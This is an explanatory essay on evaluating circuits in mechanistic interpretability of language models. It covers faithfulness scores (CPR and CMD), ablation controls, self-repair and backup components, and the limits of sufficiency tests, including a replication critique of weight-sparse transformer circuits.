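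Hanna and Mueller (2024) averaged ratios in this way in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* and got some surprising values. They studied sentences whose structure is ambiguous until a later word settles it. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if the bill begins a new clause. Their circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active features out of many thousands.

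For sentences of this type, a circuit of 65 features in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that its preference was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. Hanna and Mueller thought the circuit probably lacked many features that counteract that preference. For another type ("The guitarist knew the song"), a circuit of 179 features in Gemma-2-2b had a faithfulness of 0.07, which is within the expected range of 0 to 1 but very low. They took this as a sign that many more features were needed. When they included features with weaker effects, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and over a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many to annotate by hand.

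Their explanation is plausible, but the way they computed the score may have contributed. With only 24 sentences of each type, a few with tiny denominators could move the average a lot. They also chose features by their effect on the probability difference but computed faithfulness from the logit difference, so a circuit could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### What "98% recovered" means

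Researchers often report faithfulness as a percentage of performance recovered, which rises as the baseline gets worse. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0, where loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Setting one layer's activations to zero raises the loss to 12.0, while replacing them with an approximation raises it to only 2.2. The approximation recovers (12.0 − 2.2)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 98%, of the performance. If the baseline were mean ablation, with a loss of 3.0, the same approximation would recover only 80%, even though it still raises the model's loss by 0.2.

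We can judge whether a 0.2 increase in loss is large by asking how much less training would have produced the same loss. If each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, going from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about 2.75 doublings. Despite a score of 98%, the model with the approximation would then predict text only about as well as one trained with 15% of the compute.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) converted a recovery score into an equivalent loss of effective training compute. For an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations, the recovery score was high but still corresponded to a large loss of compute.

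The baseline also determines which faithfulness score corresponds to the decision boundary. Setting the average logit difference to 0 in the faithfulness formula gives

$$f^\star = \frac{-m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Suppose the full model's average logit difference is 4. If the fully ablated model scores 0, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.4 has an average logit difference of 1.6, so it favours the right answer on average. If the fully ablated model scores −4, a circuit with the same faithfulness has an average logit difference of −0.8 and favours the wrong answer. The boundary between favouring the right and wrong answers is at a faithfulness of 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A negative baseline is common with counterfactual ablation, because ablating everything amounts to running the model on the edited prompt, which may have a different right answer.

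### Scoring many circuit sizes at once

Circuit-finding methods usually rank components by importance, and the researcher decides how many to keep. One method may look better than another at 1% of the edges and worse at 5%. *MIB* avoids choosing a cut-off by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and taking the area under the resulting curve. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, its two scores are

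$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model. *MIB* recommends CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

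If faithfulness is 1 at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If faithfulness is 0 for the smaller half of the range and 2 for the larger half, CPR is still 1, but CMD rises to 1. CMD therefore keeps errors at different sizes from cancelling, but errors on different inputs can still cancel because the averaging over inputs happens first, so the circuit with logit differences of 1 and 5 would count as a perfect match.

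Both scores give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the range of sizes, although the circuits researchers most want are often that small. Any method also gets some credit for circuits that contain most of the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to rise to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model.

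The two scores can diverge widely. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best CMD was 0.02 and the best CPR was 2.43. On IOI in Gemma-2, an older method had a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20. CMD is never smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, which here is 2.20, so the older method's two figures must come from different circuits, with components selected differently for each score.

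In September 2026, Arora and colleagues took first place on *MIB*'s official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. At each step it picks a circuit size at random and adjusts the ranking so that the top components, in a circuit of that size, preserve the behaviour better. This is a large improvement if the aim is to find components that promote the right answer. But the circuits are poor copies of the model, since their average CMD must be at least 4.6.

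*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the same method with a new one on *MIB*'s twelve combinations of model and task, using circuits made of whole nodes. The older method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's score. The new method did much better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for the older one. Random circuits in *MIB*'s own results had CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75, although those circuits were made of edges.

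Both groups have proposed scores that give small circuits more weight by averaging over the logarithm of circuit size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cap faithfulness at 1, so a circuit gets no extra credit for exceeding the full model. They compare two rankings of components for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the second recovers nothing until the circuit includes about 1% of the components, and then overshoots the full model. The second ranking does slightly better on both CPR and CMD, but the first does better on their score, by 0.76 to 0.59. The choice of score also changes which method leads on *MIB*, where Arora and colleagues are ahead again for faithfulness under the new score.

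Instead of faithfulness, Arora and colleagues use compactness, the share of inputs on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the edited prompt's answer. It is the only one of these summaries that counts decisions, but it counts only correct ones, so reproducing the model's mistakes doesn't raise a circuit's score. To support a claim about what produces the model's behaviour, it is better to measure agreement with the model's own answers, as Geng and colleagues do for most of their tasks.

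### Reporting flips by margin

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the logit differences for every input, before and after ablation. Readers can then see the spread of the errors, count the flips in each direction, and see how flips depend on the full model's margin. The invented figures below are for 1,000 inputs.

| Full model's margin | Inputs | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
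| Below 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Above 2 | 700 | 0 | 0% |

The circuit gets 40% of the close decisions wrong, although the overall flip rate is only 2.5%. The last row shows no flips in 700 inputs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (at 95% confidence). That limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, not to inputs chosen to make the circuit fail.

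The overall rate also depends on how many close decisions the test set contains. If half the inputs in actual use had margins below 0.5 and the rest were split evenly between the other two groups, ablating the same circuit would flip about 20% of decisions.

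## What follows when removing the circuit does, or does not, destroy the behaviour?

If a model loses a behaviour when researchers ablate a circuit, the circuit may be necessary for that behaviour. But the ablation may also have damaged the model in general, or created activations so unusual that later components stopped working properly. Or the circuit may contain something that every behaviour depends on.

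If the behaviour survives, the circuit often still plays a part in it normally, because another part of the model may be able to do the same job once the circuit is removed.

### When the behaviour disappears

The simplest control is to ablate a random set of edges of the same size as the circuit. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, looked for circuits behind three scores of how useful a training example is. One score measures how steadily the model favours the right answer. When they ablated the 250 top-ranked edges for this score in a small Qwen model, the correlation between examples' scores before and after ablation was about zero, compared with 0.94 when they ablated random edges.

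The random-edge control is easy to pass because most edges in a large model do very little, so ablating almost any set of important edges will do more damage. Lee and colleagues found one circuit from high-scoring examples and another from low-scoring examples. Ablating each one separately lowered the average score by 7.0 and 7.3, compared with 1.2 for random edges. Both circuits may contain edges that the model needs to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

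A stricter control ablates other edges that also matter. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* studied whether a model continues a phrase like "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person or a thing. Besides random edges, it tested edges ranked 21 to 200, both in consecutive groups of 20 and in 100 random samples of 20. In Qwen 3 4B, ablating the top 20 edges reduced faithfulness to 0.015, while the most damaging alternative set left it at 0.583. In the other three models, no alternative set brought it below 0.69.

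Even so, the top edges may not be specific to animacy. The most important component for the animacy task in GPT-2 small is the first-layer MLP. Wang and colleagues found that it was also the only MLP whose removal by itself seriously hurt performance on IOI. The two tasks have little in common, so this MLP probably does something that many behaviours depend on.

Testing the ablated model on an unrelated task helps show whether the ablation caused general damage. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on the target task but only from 90% to 88% on the unrelated one, general damage is an unlikely explanation. If accuracy falls to chance on both, the circuit may be necessary for the target behaviour but isn't specific to it. The unrelated task should be about as hard for the model as the target task, since a model that strongly favours the right answers on an easy task can still give them despite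 considerable damage.

Neither control rules out an effect of the replacement value. Lee and colleagues switched to mean ablation for one of their three scores, which compares gradients, because zero ablation could remove the signal they wanted to measure. If it had, a large drop under zero ablation would have been weak evidence about the circuit.

The way a model fails can help separate these explanations. In the animacy experiment, the ablated edges received their values from a prompt with the opposite answer, such as "The bridge was flooded by the". A faithfulness near 0 means the model's preference moved almost all the way to its preference on that other prompt. Accuracy fell to between 2% and 11%, well below chance. General damage would more likely have left the model somewhere between the two preferences, so it is a poor explanation here.

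But one of the highest-ranked connections carries the input into the first MLP. Replacing what it carries is close to changing the verb in the prompt, so part of the result may only show that the model needs the verb as input.

### When nothing seems to change

Suppose two nodes, $A_1$ and $A_2$, both copy an input $x$, which is 0 or 1. The model answers "yes" when

$$z = \max(A_1, A_2) - 0.5$$

is positive.

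| Ablated to zero | $z$ when $x = 0$ | $z$ when $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| $A_1$ only | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| $A_2$ only | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Ablating either node alone changes nothing, but ablating both stops the model from ever saying "yes". A researcher who tested the nodes one at a time would leave both out of the circuit, although the model needs at least one of them to say "yes".

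We can measure this with an interaction, the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. If $\delta$ is the fall in $z$ caused by an ablation, then

$$I_{12} = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2.$$

When $x = 1$, this is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. A positive interaction suggests that each node can compensate for the loss of the other. If the formula used the minimum instead of the maximum, ablating either node or both would lower $z$ by 1, so the interaction would be −1. If the nodes' effects added up, it would be 0.

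Testing pairs isn't always enough. If a third node also copied $x$, ablating any two would still change nothing, and only ablating all three would show that they matter. A real model has too many combinations of nodes to test them all, just as the IOI circuit has too many subsets.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Philosophers of causation know this problem well. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that ablation research usually assumes a counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. Roughly, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause.

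A standard problem for this theory involves Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment, either alone would have broken it, so its breaking depends on neither. This is called overdetermination, and the two-node model above is an example. In pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it. Mueller classes the backup heads in the IOI circuit as pre-empted causes because they take over only when the name movers are off.

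Pre-emption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate a known cause and look for what takes its place. With overdetermination they may have no starting point, since each cause looks irrelevant when ablated alone.

It isn't clear how often exact overdetermination occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. More often, several components each add something to the answer, so each has at least a small effect. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect is above some threshold, and redundancy can push a component below it. For example, two neurons may both raise the activation of a third that is close to its maximum, so removing either one hardly changes the third neuron's activation.

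Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of computation redundantly more often than others. If so, researchers would keep missing the same kinds, which is a more serious problem than the few omissions expected in any search of a large model. It would matter a lot to someone who wants to know what the remainder does, though little to someone who only wants one component to edit.

A component can also have no overall effect even when no other component backs it up. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one component in a network may write a signal that a later component detects and cancels. Ablating the first component then leaves the output unchanged, even though its signal strongly affected the second.

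### Compensation in language models

The backup heads in the IOI circuit were an early example of compensation. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out these heads, the negative name movers and a few others. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so measuring faithfulness did not reveal that anything was missing. Removing whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit did reveal it, because the model kept much more of its performance.

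They suggested that the backups might come from dropout, which trains a network to work when parts are missing. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed. The total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally push the preferred answer's logit down, did so less once the layer promoting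 that answer was ablated. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect when ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

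Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the model did better without the head.

Some of the recovery came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before computing logits, a transformer divides its running total by a measure of that total's size. Ablating a head often makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the smaller divisor raises the remaining contributions by 2%. The new logit is $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

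They think circuit-finding can still work despite self-repair, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even when compensation hides much of their effect. Borderline components are the most likely to be wrongly included in the circuit or left out of it.

### Switches and counterweights

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. An ordinary ablation can't test this, because it compares only the intact and ablated states. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the ablation instead.

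They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons along a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is their normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. At each point they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and found that the contribution was close to a straight line:

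$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. The component contributes 0 when the core neurons are normal, 0.5 when they are at half strength and 1 when their signal is gone. A component that acted as a switch would instead stay at 0 until the signal fell below some level, then jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three values of $\lambda$ and checked them at $\lambda = \pm 0.5$, where the median error was 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. They call these 52 components counterweights because they always partly oppose the core signal, and ablation only removes the signal they were opposing.

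On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also behaved as counterweights. This is fairly good evidence against a sharp switch in those heads, though a gentle curve would also fit the result. The result of 52 out of 81 is weak evidence of how common counterweights are, because the components were chosen for having outputs that promote or suppress words about truth.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition without ablation. On ordinary text, layers in five of seven model families tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. When the researchers changed a layer's output, the next layer also adjusted the strength of its correction. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads in IOI.

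Whether the component in the example acts as a switch or a counterweight matters less than it seems when deciding what belongs in the circuit. The component contributes nothing while the core neurons are normal, so a test on the intact model would miss it in either case.

### Looking for what takes over

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in tests that leave the rest of the model intact. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with a known set $S$ already removed, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows:

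$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, $\delta_{u|S}$ is the further change from ablating $u$ after $S$ has been ablated, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. The growth reflects every interaction between $u$ and members of $S$, including those involving three or more components, so there is no need to test each combination.

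On IOI, ablating the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. With the name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by ordinary single ablations.

Gong and colleagues also ran an unusually strict control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. With these as $S$, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance. So the backups become important because of which heads are missing, not just because the model is damaged.

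The method depends on starting with a suitable $S$. If a model has three copies of the same node, removing one leaves two that can each compensate for the other, so neither shows any growth. Even on IOI, adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit only reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

### Patching in both directions

In the two-node model, either node alone is enough to produce "yes", so ablating one node to zero never changes the answer. For the same reason, if $x = 0$ and both nodes are off, switching on either one changes "no" to "yes", which reveals an effect that ablating a single node misses.

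In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues use this to sort a circuit's edges into three kinds of gate. The gates work as follows for two inputs that can each be on (1) or off (0).

| Gate | Receiving node | Switch one off when both are on | Switch one on when both are off | Interaction when switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\min(A_1, A_2)$ | Changes | No change | −1 |
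| OR | $\max(A_1, A_2)$ | No change | Changes | +1 |
| ADDER | $A_1 + A_2$ | Changes | Changes | 0 |

Most circuit-finding methods use noising, which ablates components on the normal prompt. Noising finds AND and ADDER edges but can miss OR edges. Denoising, which restores normal activations on an edited prompt, finds OR and ADDER edges but can miss AND edges. Chen and colleagues run both and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

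To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same node. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as one would expect if those heads were backups for one another.

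The gates also help explain why faithful circuits are often incomplete. A circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to reproduce the behaviour, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit tends to discard the others. On three tasks, circuits found by combining noising and denoising were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found by noising alone, but removing them did more damage. They also varied less between runs, probably because the search no longer kept just one of several interchangeable edges.

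The labels are only approximate. If the noising search keeps more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size. The three gates also can't describe every interaction. An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its inputs is on, so changing one input always changes the output. The method would label it ADDER, although switching both inputs from on to off leaves the output unchanged.

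Denoising probably works better for overdetermination than for pre-emption. It restores the values that components had in a normal run. A dormant backup did little in that run, so restoring its value should do little too. To find such a backup, researchers have to remove the primary components and let the later ones recompute, as Gong and colleagues do.

### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the whole animacy circuit from each of its four models and repeated the search on what was left. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.000433 in GPT-2 small and even less in Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. On IOI, by contrast, the backup heads took over from the name movers.

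The comparison isn't quite fair, because the animacy circuits were much larger, with 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. They may already have included some or all of any backup, in which case ablating the circuit removed the backup too. Removing the backup heads along with the name movers would also make the IOI behaviour look less robust.

A second search avoided this problem by removing only the 20 most important edges. It did slightly better, but the highest faithfulness in any model was only 0.056. The whole network scored almost exactly the same with those edges ablated, so there was hardly any of the behaviour left to find, and the search's ranking of the remaining edges was probably not the problem.

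That is good evidence against a second, independent route from the input to the answer, but weaker evidence against redundancy in later layers. The first MLP and its connection to the input are among the most important parts of the circuit, and a backup in a later layer may need the same information about the verb. Cutting the connection would then disable both the main components and their backups. Testing for such backups would require leaving the early edges intact, ablating only the later components that turn the information into an answer, and checking whether others take over.

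The study also acknowledges that a backup might appear with different data, a different score or a much larger set of edges. It kept only the prompt pairs that each model got right, about half of them, and all its prompts followed one template. A model could have another way of distinguishing people from things that it uses mainly in other kinds of sentence.

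## What follows when the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour?

If a circuit still gives the right answers when researchers ablate everything else, this shows only that the circuit can produce the behaviour when other values stand in for the rest of the model. To conclude that the full model gets its answers in the same way, researchers also need to assume that the circuit's nodes do the same thing during the experiment as in normal use, and that the circuit didn't pass just because a search tried enough circuits to find one that would.

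### Kept nodes receive different inputs

Ablating the remainder holds its outputs constant, but the circuit's nodes keep computing. When Arora and colleagues tested their neuron circuits, they held every neuron outside the circuit at its average and let the ones inside recompute. A circuit node that normally receives a signal from the remainder then receives the constant output instead, so its own value may change.

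Suppose two nodes each add up their inputs from the circuit and from the remainder. Each cell below gives the value for a sentence with a male name, then for one with a female name.

| Node | From the circuit | From the remainder | Value in the full model | Value with the remainder at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_1$ | 0, −1 | +1, +1 | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| $N_2$ | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |

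In the full model, $N_1$ is positive on male names and zero on female ones. Setting the remainder to zero makes $N_1$ zero on male names and negative on female ones. Its value is 1 higher on male names in both cases, so later nodes may be able to use it in much the same way, even though its role appears to change.

The problem is more serious with $N_2$, which is always 0 in the full model because the remainder cancels the circuit's signal. The full model therefore can't use $N_2$ to choose between "he" and "she". Ablating the remainder removes the cancellation, so $N_2$ then separates male and female names perfectly. A circuit that gets its answers from $N_2$ passes the test only because of the ablation. Mean ablation would return $N_1$ to its normal values but wouldn't fix $N_2$, because the remainder's input to $N_2$ averages zero over equal numbers of male and female names.

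### Errors that cancel

The effects of ablations can also cancel. Suppose the circuit contributes 1 to the logit difference, and two nodes outside it contribute +4 and −4. The full model's logit difference is 1. Setting both outside nodes to zero leaves it at 1, so the circuit looks complete. But ablating only the first gives −3, and ablating only the second gives 5. The sufficiency test misses these strong effects because it ablates both nodes together.

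Such a coincidence would be unlikely if researchers chose the circuit before running the test, but they usually search for a circuit that scores well. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ possible circuits of 30 nodes, and the search will favour any whose errors happen to raise their scores.

A search can even find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have. Suppose 20 nodes respond to whether a name is male or female. Ten of them push the model towards "when" over "is" as the next word after a female name, and towards "is" over "when" after a male name. The other ten do the opposite with equal strength, so the name has no effect on this choice in the full model. If a search keeps three of the first ten and ablates the rest, the resulting "circuit" predicts "when" after every female name and "is" after every male one. Testing on new prompts of the same kind wouldn't expose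 the problem, because the three nodes would respond to those prompts in the same way.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Some of the smallest circuits to pass a sufficiency test come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI group trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The constraint was meant to discourage the model from spreading one concept over many neurons, which is a major reason ordinary "dense" models are hard to understand.

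The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Each node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the running total. Every node has an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node stays on; otherwise, the method freezes the node at its average over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. After pruning, the researchers also rescale and shift the final logits,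 because pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were also necessary.

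Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. Their circuit for closing nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than the sufficiency test because nothing was ablated in the model that made the mistake, so neither altered inputs nor cancelling ablations can explain it.

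They acknowledge that the sufficiency test has limits. A stricter version would give each node in the remainder values from random training text instead of its average, and in early experiments this was much harder for their circuits to pass. They defend mean ablation partly by arguing that unnatural activations should harm a circuit far more often than they help it. This argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen at random, but pruning compares a huge number of circuits and keeps the best, so it will pick out the rare cases where the ablation helps.

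They also had a reason not to use counterfactual ablation. In a task about whether a variable holds a string or a set, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations leaves the name in place, so a circuit could reproduce the behaviour without the nodes that copy the name to where the model uses it.

### A replication that questions the circuits

In the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower. Drori then looked for signs that the circuits worked differently from the full model.

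The first test used a nonsense task in which the "right" word after "when rita went to the woods," was "when" and the right word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is". Pruning left a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

The full model presumably doesn't continue sentences this way, so the circuit would have failed if it had been scored on how well it matched the full model. But the pruning method rewards right answers, whether or not the full model gives them. The result therefore shows how much the search can achieve by itself, which makes a 30-node circuit for a real task much less impressive and a 10-node circuit somewhat less impressive.

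The second test compared attention in the full model and in the circuit. In the full model, one head that helps to choose the pronoun attends strongly from the last word of the prompt to the name. The pronoun circuit includes that head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so in the circuit it attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the nodes it keeps are active almost only on names, so averaging over all the words picks up the name. A researcher who inferred the mechanism from this circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the name.

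Third, some nodes changed roles. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the circuit. The same thing happens to $N_1$ in the example above, and it might be just as harmless here. Two others look more like $N_2$. In the circuit, one encodes at the last word whether the first name was male or female, and the other encodes whether a sentence is a question. In the full model, neither node carries that information at the last word, so neither can play the same role there.

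### Rescaling and the wrong rule

Drori also found that small circuits benefit from layer normalisation, the rescaling step that accounts for part of self-repair. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 towards the right answer, and the model divides their sum, 5, by the size of its running total, 10, to get 0.5. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes, they add 1, and dividing by 10 would give 0.1. But pruning also shrinks the running total. If its size falls to 2, the result is again 0.5, and the two nodes appear to have the same effect as all ten.

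When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but they weren't reliably more like the full model. On new kinds of prompt, the circuits did better in one model and worse in a smaller one. Drori tuned the pruning settings separately for each model, so luck with those settings may explain the difference.

Those new prompts came from the final test, a simplified version of IOI in which the model completes sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever matches the first name. During pruning the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer.

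| Names | Right answer | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Leo, Jose | him | him | her |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it can't be relying mainly on the second rule. It may use the second rule a little, which would help explain the drop. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and orderings of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders were the same, so they contained only the second rule.

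All 77 circuits had passed the same test on the same kind of prompt. Chance details of the search determined which of two rules a circuit followed, and the test could not distinguish them. More varied prompts would help to do so. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* goes further and tries to find what individual weights do across all the training text, because a component can have different functions on different inputs.

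### Objections to the critique

The replication used smaller models and zero ablation, so it does not directly test the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, which surprised one commenter, who wrote that their group had generally found the opposite. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. He also says that the results count against the pruning method and show little about whether training sparse models is a good idea.

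Another objection concerned earlier work that Drori cites as a reason for suspicion. In that work, switching off parts of a network with random weights was enough to get good performance on vision tasks, so the search for which parts to switch off had created an ability without any training. A commenter compared this to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one finds a usable screw, which doesn't prove that a screw's shape tells us nothing about its purpose. The commenter took the result to be the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that large random networks contain small subnetworks that learn well. A reply pointed out that researchers train those subnetworks but the cited work did not, and the commenter conceded the point.

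The screw comparison is still partly right, since a circuit found by searching a trained model may well be one that the model uses. But if the same search would also succeed in a random network, finding the circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it, and the claim needs other support.

Drori also checked how many of the full model's 20 most important nodes were in the circuit, measuring a node's importance by how much the loss rose when that node alone was ablated. Every circuit examined did badly. But many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all inputs and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they only keep other activations in their normal range, like node $B$ in the tiny yes-or-no model, so their absence may not show that the circuit has the wrong mechanism.

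### Ablating random and worst-case subsets

A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test that would catch cancelling ablations. The usual test ablates the whole remainder at once. The stricter one keeps the circuit on and ablates different parts of the remainder, including parts chosen to do as much damage as possible. If $a_i$ is the normal value of a node outside the circuit and $\tilde a_i$ is its replacement, the node is set to

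$$m_i\,a_i + (1 - m_i)\,\tilde a_i, \qquad 0 \le m_i \le 1.$$

The usual test sets every $m_i$ to 0, while the stricter test requires the output to stay nearly the same for every choice of the $m_i$. In the example with outside nodes of +4 and −4, the usual test shows no error, but choosing each $m_i$ at random shifts the logit difference by 1.33 on average, and the worst choice shifts it by 4. Restoring the ten opposing nodes changes the score of the three-node "circuit" for "when" and "is" from 3 to −7, an even larger shift.

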